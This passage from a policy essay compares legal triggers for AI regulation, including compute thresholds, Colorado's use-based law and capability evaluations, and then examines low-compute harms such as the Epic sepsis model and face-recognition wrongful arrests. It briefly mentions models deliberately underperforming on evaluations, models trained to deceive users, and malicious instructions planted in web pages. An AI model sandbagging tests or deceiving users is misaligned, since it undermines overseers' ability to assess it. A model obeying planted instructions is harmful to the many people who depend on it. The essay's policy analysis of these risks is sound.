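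If the testers found that the model gave a novice no more help with a pathogen than a search engine does, and was poor at cyberattacks, the company could argue that it poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission agreed, the extra duties would lapse. But if the model could guide a novice through the hardest steps in making a pathogen, the company would need strong safeguards. It might train the model to refuse such requests, watch for suspicious accounts or withhold the weights. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, and nobody can recall weights once others have copied them, so the evaluation of a model like this has to come before release.

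California's SB 53 would impose no obligations for the same model, whatever an evaluation found, because its training compute is below 10²⁶ operations. The sepsis alarm would not be subject to this procedure in either place.

The design depends heavily on the second stage, because selecting the right models achieves little if the evaluation is poor. Heim and Koessler admit that evaluation is difficult. Testers can show that a model has an ability far more easily than they can show that it lacks one. Companies can also choose favourable tests, and a model might deliberately underperform.

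Existing laws only partly follow the design of using compute as a first filter. The European Act requires every selected provider to reduce systemic risks, which seems to go further than a first filter should. To resolve this, Heim and Koessler suggest that the Act's codes of practice should vary the safeguards according to the evaluation results. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, so the Act can still cover a small but dangerous general-purpose model. The American state laws define a frontier model by compute alone and largely leave the second stage to the developer's own safety framework.

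### Harms at the point of use

Heim and Koessler reply that compute thresholds were never meant to deal with biased hiring software or faulty benefits systems, which critics say the thresholds ignore. They argue that much of this harm comes from how organisations apply a model, so the law should also regulate the application, using criteria such as the type of use. Copyright and privacy problems can arise with a general-purpose model of any size, so they want rules on these problems for all such models. They also think liability and criminal law should not depend on compute thresholds. In a full legal framework, they write, "most requirements should not hinge on the amount of training compute".

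A compute threshold can be useful even though it misses the sepsis alarm, as long as other rules cover such systems. Similarly, speed cameras are worth keeping even though they don't catch drunk drivers, provided the police also test drivers for alcohol. Heim and Koessler can cite the EU AI Act, which combines a threshold with prohibited practices and a list of high-risk uses. But the critics' objection holds where a legislature has passed only a threshold.

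*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Governor Newsom convened, takes a position close to Heim and Koessler's but with more reservations. It advises against using compute alone and concludes that thresholds, "if used at all", may work best as an initial filter. One reason is that compute doesn't measure how models spread through the economy. The report also recommends considering a model's downstream footprint, such as its use in hiring or benefits decisions. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presents SB 53 as enacting the group's recommendations, but the law has no condition based on downstream footprint.

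Wiener had faced the same charge over his earlier bill, SB 1047. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to him in August 2024 that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and other demonstrable harms. She also objected that nobody had yet developed the standard evaluations a developer would need to comply (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

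Wiener replied four days later in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), denying that the risks were hypothetical. He wrote that the bill concerned new pathogens and cyberattacks on power grids or banks, and that leading developers had themselves identified help with biological and other such weapons as a potential threat. On the missing standards, he cited a recent draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and argued that a legislature that waited for complete clarity would never pass anything.

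He also explained that California usually considers bills one at a time, whereas Congress often combines related proposals, so SB 1047 was never meant to address every harm from AI. He listed nine other bills, out of about 30 AI bills still before the legislature, that he said addressed discrimination, deepfakes and misinformation. Marcus took this as an acknowledgement that the bill was only part of the solution.

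The list is a weak answer to critics concerned with unreliable AI, because eight of the nine bills dealt with fake or AI-generated content, such as sexual deepfakes, election material and digital replicas of dead performers. Only AB 2930 concerned automated decisions. It would have required developers and users of automated decision tools to assess the tools' impact and record, among other things, how rigorous the statistical analysis was. That comes close to what these critics want, but the bill was still pending when Wiener cited it, so it wasn't yet protecting anyone, and even an enacted law does little without an agency to enforce it.

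### Compute in existing law

Training compute could matter even where no statute sets a threshold. Pistillo and co-authors suggest that courts and agencies might treat it as one sign of risk, alongside a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the setting in which people use it. In a negligence case, a court may ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. A company that had trained an exceptionally large model would find it harder to claim surprise at what the model could do, or at a sophisticated attempt to steal it. If the company had publicly promised to increase its safeguards as its models became more capable, compute could help a court decide what that promise required. Falsely claiming to keep the promise might also count as misleading advertising.

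The argument should not be reversed to excuse developers whose systems took little compute to train. A missed case is the most foreseeable failure of a sepsis alarm, however little compute went into it.

One of their more speculative ideas does apply to small systems. When a manufacturer alters the AI in a medical device, the US Food and Drug Administration may need to review the new version, and a large change in training compute could be one sign that a review is needed. This compares a system with its own earlier version, so it doesn't matter that medical software uses far less compute than a frontier model. But it would miss failures with other causes. For example, an alarm can become less accurate because a hospital starts to admit different patients, even if training compute stays the same.

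### Harms that have not happened yet

Lofgren welcomed the veto of SB 1047 and said that any framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). That standard is reasonable for harms that have already occurred, but it is difficult to apply to a harm that no model has yet been able to cause, because the best data would come from the disaster itself.

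Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay written soon after the veto, calls these "anticipated" risks, meaning dangers from abilities that models lack today but may soon develop, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. The essay argues that such abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, because those had consistently been the most capable language models. It proposes a threshold between the compute used to train GPT-4, then a leading model, and the compute expected for its successor. Developers would test every model above the threshold, and the government could raise it if the tests found nothing dangerous. User numbers would be a poor substitute for this purpose, since nobody knows them until after release.

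The same reasoning doesn't apply when people trust unreliable software too much. Regulators can learn about missed sepsis cases or wrongful benefits decisions from systems already in use, and the essay itself says that thresholds are poorly suited to racial bias and sexual deepfakes.

Its other main argument is about cost. If governments dropped thresholds and measured dangerous capabilities directly, the essay says, they would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which would be a "death knell" for many start-ups. With a threshold that rises over time, only a handful of large developers would have to comply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a similar case, arguing that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each only once or twice a year. The forecast of 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028 suggests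 that a fixed threshold would become less selective.

Investors in start-ups still objected. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), attacked limits on "how much math you're allowed to do" and asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of 10²⁶ operations (SecurityWeek, *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?*). Under SB 1047, the developer of such a model would have had to evaluate its safety and take some basic precautions. Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the bill neither banned models above a certain size nor required developers to get a licence.

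Wiener defended the 10²⁶ threshold as "a clear way to exclude" models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. Every publicly released model was then below it, and developers had already tested such models for highly hazardous capabilities. This is a better justification than any claim that danger begins at 10²⁶, because the threshold only has to separate familiar models from unfamiliar ones. The justification applied to mid-2024, and he noted that a state body would be able to change the figure after 2027.

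The bill's other protection for start-ups was a minimum training cost of $100 million. In a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, Midha objected that this had the same basic flaws as the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler's prices partly support him. At $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations to reach the minimum, or about 2.9 × 10²⁶ if the price of compute halved. The minimum would have exempted small companies, as Wiener intended, but as compute prices fell, it would also have exempted larger and larger models for reasons unrelated to their safety.

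The cost argument is strong against anyone who wants dangerous-capability tests for every model. Newsom's veto message could be read as supporting such tests, since it contrasted compute thresholds with evaluating a system's "actual risks", but the critics concerned with reliability do not propose them. Marcus wants further laws on other harms, Hooker and van der Geest would keep compute as one consideration among several, and Khlaaf and Myers West want limits on failure for each application. Under rules like these, the maker of a sepsis alarm would have to show how many patients it misses, but would not have to test whether it could design a pathogen.

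Rules of this kind also cost money, and small companies could bear much of the cost, since no compute threshold would exempt them. A defender of thresholds who cites cost as an argument against these rules would have to compare the cost of checking such systems with the harm the checks prevent. Neither Heim and Koessler nor the Transformer essay makes that comparison.

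## Other conditions that could trigger legal duties

Lawmakers who reject compute thresholds still need a way to distinguish the systems they want to regulate from ordinary software such as spreadsheets. Critics concerned with reliability usually prefer a use trigger, in which the law lists uses or defines a class of important decisions, and places duties on anyone who builds or deploys a system for them. Colorado passed the first broad American AI law of this kind in 2024. It has since repealed that law and replaced it with a narrower one, but has not yet enforced either.

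### Colorado's law and a résumé screener

Colorado's 2024 Act applied to "high-risk" AI systems, which Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes as those that were a "substantial factor" in "consequential decisions" about loans, medical care, jobs, housing and similar matters. Its central duty was to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers, the businesses that use such systems, also had to run a risk-management programme and carry out a yearly impact assessment. The Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops all three duties, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, the state senator behind both laws, told CBS News that the first had been "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs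 new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, still bases its trigger on how a technology is used, regardless of training compute. It covers seven domains: education, employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. In these domains, it applies to any technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or a ranking, that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome.

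Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a job, uses software to rank them, and interviews the top 20. If the ranking model has 100 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens of old applications, its training compute is about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than eight orders of magnitude below the 10²⁶ threshold in the state frontier laws. Colorado's law still applies because the ranking affects who gets an interview. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) discusses a very similar case and warns that the law may cover the ranking even though a manager makes the final choice.

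The software's developer must tell the employer what the tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, what its known limitations are, and how to monitor it. The employer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool, but a prominent notice near the application form is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer must explain in plain language what part the tool played and how to find out more. The applicant can correct wrong facts, such as a missing qualification, but cannot demand a correction of the score. The applicant can also ask for a human review, which the employer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output".

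That last requirement guards against overtrust and comes closer than any other part of the law to what the reliability-focused critics want. But it helps only people who ask for a review after the decision has gone against them. The law doesn't require anyone to measure how often the screener is wrong. A developer and an employer could comply even if the tool rejected good applicants more or less at random, provided the developer disclosed what it knew and the employer sent the notices and offered the reviews.

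The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may come later. The AI company xAI challenged the original Act in federal court, and the US Justice Department intervened in the case. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), the court in April 2026 barred the state's attorney general from acting on violations of either version that occur before a cut-off 14 days after the court's ruling on xAI's expected request for an injunction. Colorado adopted its final rules in late November, which gave xAI 28 days to make that request, but Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI might not make it.

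Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Fines run up to $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026), but until 2030 a business will usually get 60 days to fix the problem first. The legislature appropriated $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. The critics' point about scarce staff therefore also applies to their own remedy, since less than half of one employee's time must cover seven sectors of the state's economy.

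### Gaps in the list

The sepsis alarm would largely escape this law too. Hospitals subject to HIPAA, the federal health-privacy statute, are exempt from most of its duties except when they make employment decisions, and so are medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees. The hospital would have to give patients only a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. Public benefits are among the listed domains, but the state's Department of Law said in October that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, as Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports. An agency that ran something like the Dutch benefits algorithm would therefore have no duties under it. Two of the critics' best examples thus fall largely or entirely outside the leading American law built on their preferred trigger, though another legislature could draw the exemptions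 differently and other laws may cover some of these cases.

A list also has to anticipate how people will use AI. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubt that legislators can do this for general-purpose models, which may open up new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity. Colorado reduces the problem by listing domains instead of tools, so new kinds of hiring software are covered automatically. The domains still have to be defined, however. The adopted rules had to specify that lending includes loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*.

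General chatbots are a harder case. Colorado exempts a conversational system if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable-use policy forbids them. A chatbot company can meet its part of these conditions with a sentence in its terms of service. But Barnes & Thornburg points out that recruiters and managers may use ChatGPT or similar tools without their employer knowing. If a manager pastes in 400 résumés and asks for the best 20, the effect on applicants is the same as with the purpose-built screener. The law may well still cover the employer, because the exemption fails if "a person", here the manager, intends the tool for such a decision. To enforce it, though, the attorney general would first have to find out that the manager had used the chatbot this way.

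The law does not cover someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice at home, because no business has made a decision about them. A companion statute, the Chatbot Safety Act, forbids presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Its other main duties concern minors, self-harm, and telling users that they are talking to a machine, and none of them requires the advice to be correct.

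### Disputes over influence

Businesses can also argue that their software doesn't decide anything. Colorado's October draft rules presumed that an output had influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. The business could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the tool for separate reasons.

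Legal duties triggered by how a system is used also depend on crude proxies. If software ranks an applicant first and the manager hires her after reading every file, nobody can observe whom the manager would have hired without the ranking. A rule that presumes the ranking influenced the decision uses the ranking as a proxy for influence, much as a compute threshold uses training compute as a proxy for capability. Both rules make the error of covering some harmless cases.

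Crenshaw also wanted the rules to exempt simple "if-then" cut-offs, arguing that they involve no discretion. That request is harder to accept, because a rule that rejects everyone with a six-month gap in employment also involves no discretion and can exclude hundreds of good applicants.

CCIA (2026) wanted a test closer to California's, which covers technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Consumer groups, including EPIC, pressed for stronger rules. In California, an employer using the résumé screener can probably stay outside the rules if a manager understands the ranking, weighs other information and has the authority to depart from it. Colorado has no general exemption for human review, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different",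 whereas three states use the same compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Colorado's version addresses the critics' concern better. Overtrust happens when a person is nominally in charge but follows the machine, so a law that exempts decisions where a human has the final say risks exempting these cases. California reduces the risk by requiring real evaluation of the output, but a regulator would have to find out whether a busy manager had done any.

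### The breadth of use-based rules

Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes on AI policy, has argued that a use trigger can have a much wider scope than a compute rule, although people often assume it is the lighter option. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate this with HB 1709, a bill that Texas seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk-management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to services or jobs. An employer might have needed both documents to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the platform's algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement, or to use a language model to help draft the job description.

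Colorado's replacement avoids these two results by excluding advertising and tools used solely for drafting. But it has no exemption for small businesses, so a ten-person firm that uses software to rank résumés has to comply, even though it would never come near a compute threshold.

Use triggers reach many businesses, which is a good objection to anyone who recommends them as a way to keep regulation small. The objection is weaker against the reliability-focused critics, who think the harm is widespread and would expect a remedy to reach many businesses. For them, the question is how much to require of each business, which is largely why Colorado moved from impact assessments to notices.

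Use triggers also do little about dangers that arise before anyone uses a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if training has made a model prone to deceiving people, its users will seldom be able to detect this, and they may be the ones it deceives.

### Users and recorded harm

Legal duties could instead depend on how many users a system has. The EU's Digital Services Act takes this approach with online platforms, imposing its heaviest duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The California expert report similarly suggests considering a model's "downstream footprint." Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose a user threshold, but they give a good reason for one. A system that hundreds of millions of people and businesses depend on could do great damage if an attacker planted malicious instructions in the web pages it reads, even if it had no special capability for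 causing catastrophe.

A threshold based on the number of users would cover popular chatbots that give unreliable advice. Colorado's law misses these chatbots, and so do compute thresholds if the model is small. However, nobody can count users until after release, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody knows how many copies are running. A user count can also leave out people the system affects. Perhaps 200 nurses and doctors use the sepsis alarm, while tens of thousands of patients depend on it. Counting the people affected would be better, but harder.

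Demonstrated harm is the most direct trigger. A regulator could step in once incident reports showed, for example, that a medical alarm had missed a certain number of patients. This suits frequent, individually small failures, because regulators can act on early cases to protect later patients. It depends on someone noticing that the software was at fault, and it can't prevent a disaster that happens only once.

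### Capability evaluations

For catastrophic risks, the ideal trigger would be a model's dangerous ability. Legal duties might apply to any model that gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen. They would then cover small models that are dangerous but not large ones that are harmless.

A trigger based on a model's abilities can't work before training. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even during training, those abilities are hard to establish and may still be changing. They also point out that developers would have an incentive not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. Colorado's duty to disclose "known" limitations creates the same incentive on a smaller scale.

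Heim and Koessler's two-stage design largely answers the point about incentives, because developers above a compute threshold must test their models and can't avoid further duties by choosing not to. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't rule out a capability trigger either, provided that it covers only clear cases and lawmakers draft it cautiously. But a capability trigger would do nothing about the sepsis alarm, because it relies on tests for dangerous abilities, and the alarm is dangerous because of its limitations.

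### Thresholds that move with the frontier

Hooker has proposed two changes that would keep compute as a trigger but make the threshold less rigid. One would replace the fixed number with a percentile, so that the law covers, for instance, the top 5 per cent of recent models by training compute. The threshold would then rise as developers used more compute, without a vote in the legislature.

The effect of a percentile threshold depends heavily on which models are counted. If a register holds 200 models, the top 5 per cent is 10 of them. If developers then add 800 small models, the top 5 per cent of the new total of 1,000 is 50, so the law covers 40 more of the original models although nothing about them has changed. A percentile threshold also covers the same share of models every year, whether that year's models are harmless or many of them are dangerous. Developers can know the cutoff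 in advance only if the law uses an earlier year's figures.

Her other proposal is an index that combines compute with further measures of risk. The index could account for the setting in which a system is used, but someone has to choose the weights. Suppose it averages two scores out of ten, one for compute and one for the danger of the setting. The sepsis alarm might score 0 and 10, and a chatbot that scored 5 on both would have the same average. No cut-off could then cover the alarm without also covering the chatbot. Setting a separate limit for each measure would solve this, but the law would then have two triggers instead of an index.

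*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper that criticised pre-training compute as a proxy, discusses a threshold based on time. A model would count as frontier if its performance were no more than a set period, such as a year, behind the best available. This would cover a small model that matches last year's leader, however little compute it took. However, the threshold needs agreed tests of general performance, and it could miss a model that trails the leaders overall but matches them at cyberattacks. Models would also drop out of coverage as the frontier advanced, even though one that can help a novice make a pathogen today will still be able to in three years.

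### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large developers as companies and mostly stop sorting models. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They start from a premise much like Narayanan and Kapoor's, that safety is often a property of the systems and processes around a model, but they conclude that the developer runs the processes that matter most at the frontier.

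They see frontier AI developers as more like banks than drug makers. American law regulates drugs largely product by product, because what a company does later seldom makes a pill that has left the factory more dangerous. It regulates many financial firms as firms, because a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. Rules about the properties of individual AI models would not cover a company that lets a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or combines two models that are harmless separately.

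A company-based law also avoids having to define, as a model-based law must, when a fine-tuned or recombined system counts as a new model that needs a new report. It can instead require developers to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities they have found. A spending test would also cover well-funded laboratories with almost no sales, which face lighter duties under the revenue conditions in the state laws.

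A developer might try to split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long treated related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. They take more seriously the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to models well behind the frontier, made by firms that spend far less. They admit they have no very good answer to this.

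Their proposal is an alternative to compute thresholds more than to use triggers. They leave aside narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, and say that rules on particular uses may still be necessary. They also accept, as a possible intermediate step, a mixed design in which one model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations brings the whole company under the law. The three state laws are already close to this mixed design.

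### Four tests

The table rates each trigger on whether a regulator can tell before deployment that it has been met, whether this is easy to verify, and which of the two disputed kinds of danger the trigger covers.

| Trigger | Known before deployment | Cheap to verify | Catches low-compute harm | Catches new dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, even before training | Mostly | No | Partly: only if it takes a lot of compute |
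| Use | Partly: not for general chatbots | No | Yes, within the listed domains | No |
| Number of users | No | Partly: not for published weights | Partly: only in popular systems | No |
| Demonstrated harm | No | No | Yes, after the first victims | No |
| Capability evaluation | Yes, but not before training | No | No | Yes, if testers look for the right ability |
| Percentile of compute | Partly: if based on earlier years | Partly: needs a register | No | Partly |
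| Time behind the best model | Yes, but not before training | Partly | No | Mostly |
| Multi-measure index | Only once every measure is in | No | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |
| Company's research spending | Yes | Mostly | No | Partly: only at large developers |

No row passes all four tests, mainly because the relevant facts emerge at different times. Before training, a regulator can see only a model's inputs, such as chips, data and money, which are fairly easy to check and give some warning of new abilities. The abilities themselves appear during training, and finding them takes skilled testers. The facts that determine whether a system will harm a patient or a job applicant often emerge only when an organisation installs it and its staff begin to rely on it.

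An index can include all of these facts, but it can't be calculated until the last one is available, and even the most expensive one must be collected. A trigger based only on inputs is quick and inexpensive to apply, but it can't be used to distinguish the sepsis alarm from a harmless program, because the same laptop and the same amount of data could train a program that predicts how many lunches the hospital canteen will sell.

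## Whether harm from unreliable systems depends on training compute

The sepsis alarm in the earlier examples is invented, but hundreds of American hospitals have used a real one. That real alarm, benefits software, police face recognition and a speech transcriber provide some of the best evidence that systems trained with little compute can do serious harm. There is less evidence on whether systems trained with far more compute fail less often, and it is more mixed.

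### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose medical-records software many hospitals use, released its sepsis prediction model in 2018. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score reaches a level chosen by the hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67 per cent, even though it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

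A common measure of such a model is its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63, while Epic's documentation and related studies had put it between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Part of the gap comes from how sepsis was defined. Epic identified it from billing codes, which a researcher quoted in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* called imprecise, though he didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong.

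Epic replied that the study had used a hypothetical alert setting, without the tuning a hospital should do first. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have flagged 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. This is a fair point, since 183 early warnings could justify many false alarms.

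The objection about hypothetical settings has less force against *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which studied the alert in live use, at Epic's recommended setting, in two county emergency departments in Houston. Across 145,885 visits in 2023, the alert gave warning within the six hours before onset in only 14.7 per cent of sepsis cases. When a patient had both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after onset half the time, and the median warning was zero minutes.

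Hospitals had some reason to trust the model, since it came with records software they already used and the developer's figures looked respectable. Few outsiders could inspect it, and health systems commonly install such tools without first testing them on their own patients. The overtrust was mostly on the part of institutions. A nurse who sees seven false alarms for every real one may well learn to ignore them all, which is a different problem from overtrust. The model's failures likely harmed patients, but none of these studies counted deaths, and nobody has measured how many patients were harmed.

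Its training compute was tiny. The original model is a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Jercich gives the size of the data that Epic used to build and validate it as 405,000 patient encounters. Counting operations, one of the methods in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, gives a rough figure. Assume, as for the invented alarm, 100 predictors, 100 passes through the data and six operations per parameter, with one row of data per encounter:

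6 × 100 × 405,000 × 100 ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

That is more than fourteen orders of magnitude below the European threshold of 10²⁵. The numbers of predictors and passes are guesses, but the conclusion hardly depends on them. Even if Epic had used a hundred rows per encounter and repeated the whole calculation a thousand times to choose the best penalty, the total would be 2.4 × 10¹⁵, more than nine orders of magnitude below the threshold.

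Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, a sequence of decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's alert to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

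| Health system | AUC | Alert score needed | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case due within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The improvement probably had little to do with compute, since training either version would take very little compared with a language model. The original's use of antibiotics as a predictor was one suspected flaw. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on them will tend to warn late. Yet as of August 2025 more than 100 organisations still used the original.

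The old version's results are more informative about the role of compute, because its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems even though its training compute was the same at all of them. The 2026 study suggests that patient differences explain much of the variation in the new version's results, which were better where more people arrived with sepsis than developed it in hospital.

### Benefits systems in the Netherlands and Australia

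The Dutch tax agency's risk model for childcare benefits is the critics' best-known case. The agency used it to score claimants on attributes such as dual nationality and income, and to choose whom to investigate for fraud. Van der Geest lists unjust debt collection, the separation of families and suicides among the results. The wider scandal affected tens of thousands of parents. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the authorities' conduct in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

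It is hard to say how much of this harm the model caused. Van der Geest writes that the system devastated lives, but the model only selected people for examination. Officials decided that those people had committed fraud, and a harsh reading of the law let the agency reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small paperwork error. Random selection would also have ruined families under those rules, though it would not have singled out people with two nationalities. The case supports the premise that harm comes from a whole system in its setting, but for the same reason it is weaker evidence about the reliability of models.

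Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was simpler still. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits for the other half and truthfully reported no income. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. The government would then demand money back unless she could prove otherwise.

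In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people this way. Overtrust only partly explains these claims. Averaging seemed plausible and the tax data were official, but a royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had raised doubts about the method's legality before the scheme began.

Robodebt isn't AI in any useful sense. Nobody trained it, so its training compute was zero, and the EU AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Critics shouldn't count it as evidence about AI models, but it supports their preference for triggers based on use. A law covering any technology that influences decisions about benefits would apply to simple averaging as well as to a neural network. Colorado's law would do this if it didn't exempt government agencies.

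### Mistaken arrests after face-recognition matches

Face-recognition software compares a photograph of a suspect with a database and returns the people who look most similar. It may return a convincing lookalike when the suspect isn't in the database, so police policies often allow a match to be used only as a lead. The known wrongful arrests mostly happened because officers did not go on to look for other evidence.

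Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent nearly six months in jail from July 2025 over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota. In her complaint, as reported in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she says she had never been to the state and alleges that a Fargo detective sought a warrant based on a facial recognition match from Clearview AI without corroborating it. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports that, according to the complaint, police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges. If so, whether the match led to jail depended on which police department handled it. Prosecutors dismissed the charges in December 2025, and the city later acknowledged errors in the investigation.

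Facial recognition systems that have been in use for years still make such mistakes. Robert Dillon became a suspect in a child-enticement case in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, more than 300 miles from where he lived, after a match from a system that a county sheriff's office has operated since 2001. Police arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* counts him among at least 15 people whom American police have wrongly arrested after incorrect matches.

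A case in Reno, Nevada, helps explain why police believed the software. In September 2023 a casino's facial recognition system matched Jason Killinger, supposedly with complete certainty, to a man the casino had banned. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driver's licence with his photograph. The officer arrested him anyway, and suspected him of conspiring with someone at the motor-vehicle department to get false papers. City lawyers' filings suggest that police considered the software "so reliable" that they asked the casino to help identify suspects, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The officer has since testified that the arrest should never have happened.

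Courts have begun to apply ordinary constitutional law to these harms. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed for cheque fraud after a face match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling is preliminary. It concerns how the detective used the match, and the size of the model is irrelevant to it.

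Developers seldom disclose how much compute they used to train these systems, but a generous estimate is possible. A network that used 10¹¹ operations per image and trained on ten billion images, counting repeats, would need 10²¹ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the European threshold.

Fifteen wrongful arrests over several years is a small number for a whole country, but it is surely an undercount. A defendant may never learn that software picked him out, and an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer quoted by Attack of the Fanboy says some police avoid keeping notes about using AI. Without knowing how many searches the police ran, nobody can say whether the software misleads them once in a hundred searches or once in a million.

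### Invented speech in Whisper transcripts

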